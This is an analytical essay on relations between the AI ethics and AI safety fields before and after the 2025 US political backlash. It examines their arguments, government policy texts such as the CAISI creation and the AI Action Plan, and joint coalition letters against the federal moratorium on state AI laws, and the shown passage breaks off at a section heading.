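# AI ethics and AI safety after the 2025 political backlash: did the two fields draw together or apart?

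## The two fields and their quarrel before 2025

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and advocates who study the harms of artificial intelligence and press companies and governments to prevent them. People in AI ethics work on bias, discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and other harms of systems already in use, and on who holds power over those systems. People in AI safety work on severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, catastrophic misuse and, at the extreme, human extinction. For some years before 2025, well-known members of the two communities argued in public about which of these problems deserved attention.

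From January 2025, US officials attacked both kinds of work, calling fairness research ideological and safety rules a drag on American competitiveness. A common opponent can turn rivals into allies, but judging whether this backlash did so requires knowing how far apart the two communities were beforehand.

### Two research traditions

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what might happen to people once machines became far more intelligent than they are. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those worries into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they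 cannot check themselves. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers where they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers look for the source of a failure in the data, institutions and history behind a system, while safety researchers more often suspect a badly specified objective. For example, Raesetje Sefala uses computer vision to study how the geography of apartheid in South Africa has changed, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a profile from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Sefala is a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru, a computer scientist, founded.

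The ethics field has two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures share few methods. Safety researchers almost never include affected people as study participants, and ethics researchers make little use of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes internally. Both groups worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

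The two fields get their money from different places. The MacArthur Foundation supports DAIR, according to the foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, received about $4.2 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, more than from any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Researchers in both fields work at universities and at nonprofits, such as Data & Society in ethics and the Center for AI Safety in safety. Some ethics researchers also work on company teams, and some safety researchers work inside the laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

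### The distraction argument

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Goudarzi, 2023).

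Critics in AI ethics objected to this alarm with the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case in Scientific American that August, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. (Bender was still making it in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).) Technology experts from Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere had already framed the complaint as one about who gets heard. Coding Rights' *Open letter to news media and policy makers* contrasted their marginal place in consultations with the reception of Hinton, whom policymakers and chief executives sought out as soon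 as he quit Google and warned about digital intelligence.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they recommend self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

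Swoboda and colleagues object mainly to the claim about causation. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the arrival of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. Greater investment could in any case fund work on both kinds of harm. They add that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Co-author Risto Uuk works at FLI, so the paper comes partly from one side of the quarrel, but its argument about causation can be judged on its merits.

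Still, a lack of evidence that talk of existential risk diverted resources is only weak evidence that it did not, and legislative time is harder to expand than investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, judged in 2025 that existential concerns had often eclipsed material harms in the policy fights of 2023. It also recalled Vice President Kamala Harris's November 2023 speech in London, on the sidelines of a British summit on AI safety, about people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory systems. The speech fits the institute's complaint, since Harris felt a need to correct the agenda, but the summit also gave present harms prominent attention they might not otherwise have received.

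### The scoping argument

The safety field's complaint about the ethics field, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to turn into a change in a model's architecture or training.

Ethics researchers can answer with tools they have produced: datasheets that document the data behind a system, model cards that document the model itself, and audits that detect bias. For policy, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* offered the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a starting point. The White House published this set of five principles in October 2022. The principles are more useful to a legislator than to an engineer, who would still have to decide what to build.

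A more basic reply is that the engineer's test is too narrow. If police make wrongful arrests because they relied on face recognition, the remedy may be a rule for the police, which no change to the model would supply. AI safety also has loose concepts of its own. Roytburg and Miller note that its researchers often treat benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as proxies for alignment with human values, a habit critics call "safetywashing".

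### The pause letter of 2023

The distraction argument was made most publicly two months before the extinction statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The first work in its first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the hazards of ever larger language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

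All four objected in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They wrote that AI's harms were already happening and came from the acts of the people and companies deploying it, and they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and said they had proposed them first. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that both short-term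 and long-term risks were serious.

People's positions on the letter did not always match their field. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, disliked it but took catastrophe seriously. She told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, both signed the letter. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* took a middle position, accepting that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were all real risks but arguing that the letter misdescribed them.

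The signers also wanted independent audits, liability for harm and new regulators, all compatible with the accountability that the four critics demanded. The two sides could have agreed on several rules, but they disagreed about the reasons for them and about who had the standing to raise the alarm.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill built around the safety community's main concern. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and crossed a threshold of computing power. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), it would have required developers of these models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, publish a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor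 every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it measured support after suggesting amendments.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the distraction argument against SB 1047, saying it put hypothetical risks ahead of demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Sorting risks by use is close to what an ethics researcher would do. But the message also supports Wiener's reply, because Newsom reported signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. In that session,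 at least, work on catastrophic risk did not stop California from legislating on present harms.

The bill also had supporters well outside AI safety. Its sponsors listed the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation as supporters in a press release reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women each wrote to Newsom, according to the latter's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

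Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). Aguirre (2024), speaking for FLI in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, blamed the same companies, which in his view wished to be "accountable to no one". So a safety organisation and a critic of the industry had found a common adversary months before the backlash began. Most of these allies were unions and campaign groups, however, so their support is weak evidence of what the researchers who had rejected the pause letter thought.

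### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the fields treat each other. One is radical confrontation, in which members of one field try to discredit the other. As an example, they cite a 2024 paper by Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that the focus on future existential threats obscures harm from present-day systems. Such confrontation can expose undefended assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attack.

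Disengagement means refusing to deal with the substance of the disagreement, as when a researcher dismisses it as community drama and returns to technical work. Nearly all the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified fall into this category.

In compartmentalized coexistence, the fields share a venue or a project, but one works on fairness and the other on alignment, and nobody studies how the two interact. An example would be a conference with parallel tracks for the two fields.

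Critical bridging requires more of both sides, who have to set out where they disagree and still build something together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body for both fields. In a single paper, bridging might mean using reward modelling, a safety technique for learning what people prefer, to study whose preferences a system ought to follow.

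The scheme describes research papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and lobbying out of their study. It can also be applied to politics, but most coalition letters would then awkwardly count as coexistence. The two researchers observe that groups in that mode can present a united front to regulators without settling their differences.

### What would count as drawing together

Four kinds of act leave a public record, and each can point either way.

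| Act | Drawing together | Drawing apart |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Organisations from both fields sign the same letters, more than once | They write separately about the same bill, or one side refuses to sign |
| Proposing | A joint text contains protections that each field would otherwise seek alone | One field accepts a deal that gives up the other's protections |
| Funding | A funder of one field pays for work in the other, or both draw on one fund | Funders retreat to their own field or pay for opposing campaigns |
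| Publishing | More papers have authors from both fields | A growing share of collaborations stays inside each field |

Of these, a signature takes the least effort and is the easiest to misread. Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Common Cause are consumer and democracy groups that belong to neither field and sign letters with both. If theirs are the only names that two lists share, the overlap doesn't show that the fields are working together. A joint proposal is better evidence, particularly when a group works for a protection its own members would not have asked for. Papers take time to appear, so work published in mid-2025 may well have begun before the backlash. If the fields simply continued not to engage with each other, that would count as neither drawing together nor moving apart.

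A clear change in relations between the two fields after January 2025 would not prove that the backlash caused it. Some of the change had started earlier, as the coalition for SB 1047 shows. The political climate had also begun to turn. The AI Now Institute saw the first signs of a government bent on helping the industry near the end of President Biden's term, and cites an October 2024 speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. During the same period as the backlash, models became more capable and members of Congress proposed preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. An organisation that has worked for years on a state law against algorithmic discrimination has reason to join a letter against preemption whether or not any official has insulted its research.

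The case that the backlash caused the cooperation would be stronger if participants said they were working together because of the attacks. It would be stronger still if cooperation grew more among the organisations that officials had singled out than among others.

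## Government texts: what was attacked in each field, and what was spared

In 2025 US officials accused AI safety of slowing industry and AI ethics of imposing an ideology. Federal safety work on weapons, cyberattacks and the inner workings of models continued under new names, but fairness disappeared from the government's lists of research priorities.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out both complaints on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the British safety summit of 2023. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He thought countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

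Vance also questioned the motives behind safety rules. He said the companies asking for regulation were very often the ones that already dominated the market, so governments should ask whether a rule would serve the public or those companies. Critics in AI ethics had voiced a similar suspicion of technology executives in 2023, but they wanted stricter rules, while Vance wanted fewer.

He criticised work on fairness separately. He said governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", and gave the example of image generators that showed George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would be free from "ideological bias".

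Some concerns of each field escaped criticism, even in Vance's speech. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. On labour, a long-standing subject of AI ethics, he promised workers a say in major policy decisions, although he dismissed the fear that AI would replace them.

### Britain drops "safety" and "bias"

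Three days later the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its staff would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to research criminal misuse.

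In a statement published by the UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that his department dealt with bias outside the institute, for instance through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He did not call fairness research illegitimate. He also kept the safety field's main worry within the institute's mission. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

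Kyle said the new name better fit the priorities the team had always had. Kraus (2025) disagrees in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, because the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

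The timing of the British renaming suggests American influence, and the British and American governments had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Kraus ranks the Trump administration first among the causes of a wider retreat from AI safety in liberal democracies. But he also blames industry pressure and competition between states, and he notes that France had turned against strict rules by late 2023, a year before Trump's election. The renaming fits the pattern of the backlash, but Washington may not have caused it.

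### The instructions to partners

The US AI Safety Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST had also set up a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations to help develop ways of measuring AI systems. NIST's published member list includes Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, and two safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The consortium that NIST was about to change thus included groups from both AI ethics and AI safety.

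In March 2025 the institute's partners received new instructions that no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. Of that year's American texts, the revised instructions came closest to attacking both fields at once, because they removed the name of each.

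A comparison of two public lists shows what remained. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency invited organisations with expertise in any of 17 areas. By October 2026 NIST listed 11. Seven had gone:

- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- AI red teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methodologies, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it

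The only addition was "security vulnerabilities". Explainability, interpretability, testing and evaluation all stayed. The stated purpose also changed, from making AI safe and trustworthy to promoting its development.

A safety researcher could still fit under several of these headings. A fairness researcher could perhaps apply under data documentation or evaluation, but fairness no longer had its own heading. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the consortium's activities had been unclear since its creation, so the lists are better evidence of what NIST wanted than of how much research the deletions ended.

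### From safety institute to CAISI

The safety institute's future looked doubtful in early 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears that staff cuts would gut it, but also noted that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI at his confirmation hearing. On 3 June, Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

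Lutnick justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) by saying that for far too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ...". Yet most of the tasks he gave the new centre concerned national security. Its staff were to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. They would also represent the United States against foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. Bias and discrimination were not among the tasks.

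MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie wrote the piece for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. That reading is fair for people who work on the risks of biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is less convincing for people who worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI, because Lutnick's list did not include that risk from American models, and an official could easily rule it out as not yet demonstrable.

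### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, treated work on loss of control more favourably. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative technology for the Pentagon. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

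The White House also asked CAISI to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its biosecurity proposals went beyond voluntary measures. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this. Safety researchers could find much of their agenda in these parts of the plan, although the White House justified them by the needs of defence and not by a fear of superintelligence.

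In the plan, the White House treated fairness as something to remove. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the harms of AI systems. The framework does not specifically mention misinformation, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, so on that point at least, officials were reacting to the framework's reputation rather than its wording.

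Other parts of the ethics agenda survived. The plan included research on how AI affects jobs, retraining for workers who lose theirs, and guidance to help courts detect deepfaked evidence. It also cited a law Trump had signed against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. The plan thus treated harms to workers and to victims of forgery as public problems, but excluded discussion of harms that follow lines of race or sex. It also ordered a review of investigations the Federal Trade Commission had opened under President Biden, to check whether any placed an undue burden on AI innovation. That review could weaken protection for all consumers.

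### The order against "woke AI"

On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an executive order on what he called "woke AI", meaning models that he believed put progressive ideology ahead of accuracy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) states that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". The order uses "existential", the safety field's word for its gravest risks, to criticize the ethics field.

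The order's definition of DEI includes unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, concepts that fairness researchers use to explain why a system treats some groups worse than others. It also includes discrimination by race or sex. One of Trump's examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for people of other races.

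At the signing, Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", as quoted in WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. By fairness he meant political neutrality in a chatbot's answers. AI ethics researchers more often apply the word to decisions about hiring, lending and policing. A language model could meet Trump's standard and still rank job applicants in a way that disadvantages women.

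The order's legal effects are narrower than its language suggests. It governs the large language models that federal agencies buy, and it cautions against regulating models in the private market. A supplier can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the instructions it gives its model. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier pays to remove the system. Nothing in the order stops a company from testing a hiring tool for discrimination. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, so officials put security ahead of their campaign against ideology.

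### Did security survive while equity was removed?

The table sets the six texts side by side.

| Text | Field named | Charge | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Safety by name; fairness as "ideological bias" | Safety rules slow progress and favour incumbents; social agendas distort AI | Protection of AI and chips from adversaries; a voice for workers |
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Both: "safety" left the name and "bias" the remit | None; Kyle called it a clearer description of the institute's job | Weapons, cyberattack, crime and risks from models themselves; bias work elsewhere in the department |
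| Instructions to partners, March 2025 | Both | "Ideological bias" | Interpretability, evaluation and, by 2026, security vulnerabilities |
| Creation of CAISI, June 2025 | Safety, by its removal from the name | Censorship and regulation in the guise of national security | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; study of foreign AI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fairness, as DEI | "Social engineering agendas" | Interpretability, control, robustness and biosecurity; deepfakes and jobs |
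| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Fairness, as DEI | Ideology distorts the truth | Purchases for national security systems, by exception |

In the United States, it is broadly true that security work survived under new names while officials singled out equity work for removal. In Britain, equity work either moved to another office or was already there and stayed, and Kyle still described it as legitimate.

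Even in the United States, some of the hostility to AI safety was really hostility to fairness. Kraus explains that many Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, complained that the safety standards promoted by one AI policy nonprofit matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The confusion had some basis, since NIST and its British counterpart had both treated fairness and catastrophic misuse as safety issues. A group working on the risk of biological weapons could answer Cruz by explaining that it didn't work on race or gender, which a group working on racial discrimination could not do.

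A few methods from AI ethics survived without their original vocabulary. When NIST relaunched its consortium in May 2026, it set up six task groups. One is writing standard templates for documenting datasets and models, the same purpose as the ethics field's datasheets and model cards. Another is developing tools to assess the risks and impacts of AI. The only group with "bias" in its name, however, works with an intelligence research agency on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. The problems it lists include misinformation, leaks and faulty reasoning, but not discrimination. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

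### The turn of 2026

After Anthropic's Mythos model arrived in April 2026, the White House took the national-security risks of AI more seriously, but its treatment of CAISI did not immediately improve. The researcher Collin Burns lost his post as the centre's leader that same month, after four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026). Khanna reported that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. He wrote that in August the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a task the AI Action Plan had given it. Khanna belongs to the opposition, but the vacancy and the missing publications suggest that the security programme was not flourishing.

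The larger change came on 29 September, when Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use it, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

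The signers of the 2023 pause letter had asked for independent audits, and California's SB 1047 would have required them for the largest models. The administration, whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety," was now asking companies for safety teams and auditors, though no law compelled companies to comply. The safety field had therefore recovered some of what it had lost, including the government's use of the word "safety."

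The official texts contain no comparable change on fairness. Three weeks after the accord, NIST updated its list of wanted expertise, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout but still leaving out fairness and responsible AI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could in principle require auditors to check for discrimination, but a promise to set up safety teams and hire auditors does not itself require such checks.

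State AI law was one area where the administration threatened both fields alike. The AI Action Plan recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It came after Congress had debated the moratorium and five months before Trump signed an order against state AI laws. State laws on algorithmic discrimination and on catastrophic risk were equally exposed.

Safety groups could therefore keep the government's attention by talking about security and avoiding the subject of race, which would have moved them away from AI ethics. But the threat to state laws gave both fields something to defend together. Government documents don't show how either community responded, so the evidence has to come from what the groups signed, proposed and paid for, including letters to Congress and the People's AI Action Plan, a civil-society response to the White House's own plan.

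## Joint letters against federal bans on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. When Congress had overridden state laws in other fields, it had usually set a national standard, but this moratorium did not include one. Hundreds of organisations wrote to Congress to oppose it, and AI safety groups and AI ethics groups signed some of the letters together.

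### What the moratorium covered

The proposed federal ban would have stopped states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Haykel (2025) analysed the wording for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*. Automated decision systems included any computation, based on AI or statistics, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced or replaced a human decision. The ban would therefore have covered laws on programs that rank prospective tenants as well as laws on frontier models. It exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt, laws that apply to AI and other technologies alike and, in the House version, criminal penalties.

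For AI ethics, the most prominent law at risk was the Colorado AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* that ARI thought the moratorium would probably void it. The moratorium would probably also have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring. For AI safety, it would have curbed frontier-model bills like California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, whose sponsors wanted developers of powerful models to run safety tests and assess risks. In mid-2025 the ethics field was defending laws that states had already enacted, while the safety field was mostly trying to keep states free to pass safety laws.

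Supporters of the moratorium also grouped the two kinds of law together. In *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the RAISE Act and Colorado's law "prime examples of costly mandates". The idea of a moratorium seems to have come from Thierer, who proposed a "learning period" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That was eight months before the backlash began, but the Trump administration later supported the moratorium.

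TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had suggested a narrower moratorium that covered only state laws about the development of frontier models. It would have threatened the safety field's bills but left most laws on hiring or housing alone. The House chose the wider ban, which threatened laws that mattered to both fields.

### Who signed which letter

Demand Progress, one of the consumer and democracy groups, organised the first big letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). On 19 May, five days after a House committee approved the moratorium, 142 organisations signed it. They cited discrimination, sexualised chatbot conversations with children, biased health-care decisions and deepfakes, and warned that unregulated AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. On 25 June Demand Progress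 sent the Senate an updated version with one more signer, the Center for American Progress Action Fund.

The letter gave more space to AI ethics than to AI safety. Its signers cited documented cases of harm to children, patients and women, but they mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks only at the end of one sentence. They also referred to "unpredictable safety risks" without explaining them, and they did not mention loss of control, the safety field's most distinctive worry.

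Civil rights groups sent their own letter on 12 June. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had 60 signers, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union but no AI safety organisation. The signers defended the Colorado AI Act by name and warned that the moratorium could block state laws requiring accuracy tests for face recognition. They noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by the technology were Black. They wanted the whole clause removed, arguing that no edits could save it.

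A third set of letters was about children. On 21 May, Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families, wrote with Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and two organisations for children and young people. According to Common Sense Media (2025), 77 groups took part. They objected that the moratorium would block bills including those on sexualised AI companions and on whistleblowers.

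ARI joined the leaders of this coalition in a letter on 30 June. MacKenzie announced it for ARI in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, describing it as a letter from more than 130 groups. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the 2023 pause letter, signed it, as did the NAACP and conservative organisations such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wrote about children and artists, and did not mention discrimination or biological weapons.

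Demand Progress organised two more letters that year, one to President Trump in July and one to congressional leaders in November. The table shows where some of the main organisations stood.

| Organisation | 19 May | 12 June | 25 June | 30 June | 23 July | 19 Nov. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | | | | | | |
| Encode AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
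| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **AI ethics** | | | | | | |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Civil rights** | | | | | | |
| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
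| NAACP | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Of the six letters, Encode and Data & Society signed the same five, which meets the condition that organisations from both fields sign together more than once. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose founder Timnit Gebru had rejected the pause letter, also signed four of those five. FLI signed one letter with Data & Society but none with DAIR. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, signed none of the six.

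Deciding which groups belong in the safety column takes some judgement. According to Lima-Strong, ARI has received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, but also from the Omidyar Network. Its work on the moratorium covered both fields' concerns. Haykel's paper examined individual state laws on hiring discrimination, face recognition and chatbots and estimated which ones the moratorium would block. This took far more effort than signing a letter, and most of it went into laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Leadership Conference's letter contained no comparable defence of the RAISE Act.

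An organisation's absence from the table is harder to interpret. Obsolete reported that FLI lobbied against the moratorium, but FLI did not sign Demand Progress' letters. Amba Kak, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the moratorium's message "really unconscionable" in the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, but the institute was not on the May or June lists. The organisers of the 30 June letter were responding to a text released the night before, so they may not have reached everyone.

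### Counting the shared names

The three June letters show what signatory overlap can and cannot measure. Demand Progress had 143 signers on 25 June, the Leadership Conference had 60 and the children's coalition had 134. Counting only exact matches, so that an organisation and its separate education fund do not count as one, gives these results:

| Letters compared | Shared signers | From AI safety | AI ethics research institutes |
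|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June and 25 June | 27 | None | None |
| 25 June and 30 June | 24 | Encode, ARI | Data & Society |
| 12 June and 30 June | 9 | None | None |

The civil rights letter shared 27 signers, nearly half its total, with Demand Progress' letter, the largest overlap of the three. None of the 27 was a safety group, so this overlap shows nothing about relations between the two fields. The slightly smaller overlap of 24 organisations is more informative because three of them come from those fields. The other 21 included the teachers' union AFT, Greenpeace, consumer groups and children's advocates.

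Only four organisations signed all three letters: Access Now, Demand Progress, Economic Security Project Action and P Street. Access Now defends digital rights, which overlaps with AI ethics. The others campaign on consumer protection, the economy or corporate power more generally. Groups like these sustained the opposition across the letters, so safety and fairness researchers could have followed their lead without speaking to each other.

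Organisations that signed a joint letter didn't necessarily agree with every word. The signers of Demand Progress' letters in May and June called AI "this nascent industry". The Leadership Conference signed both, although between them it had told senators in its own letter that AI was "no longer a nascent industry". An organisation that can overlook a contradiction with its own letter can also overlook a clause about biological weapons, so DAIR's signature is poor evidence that its researchers had changed their minds about catastrophic risk. The signature does show that they were willing to appear beside people who worry about that risk.

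### The 99 to 1 vote

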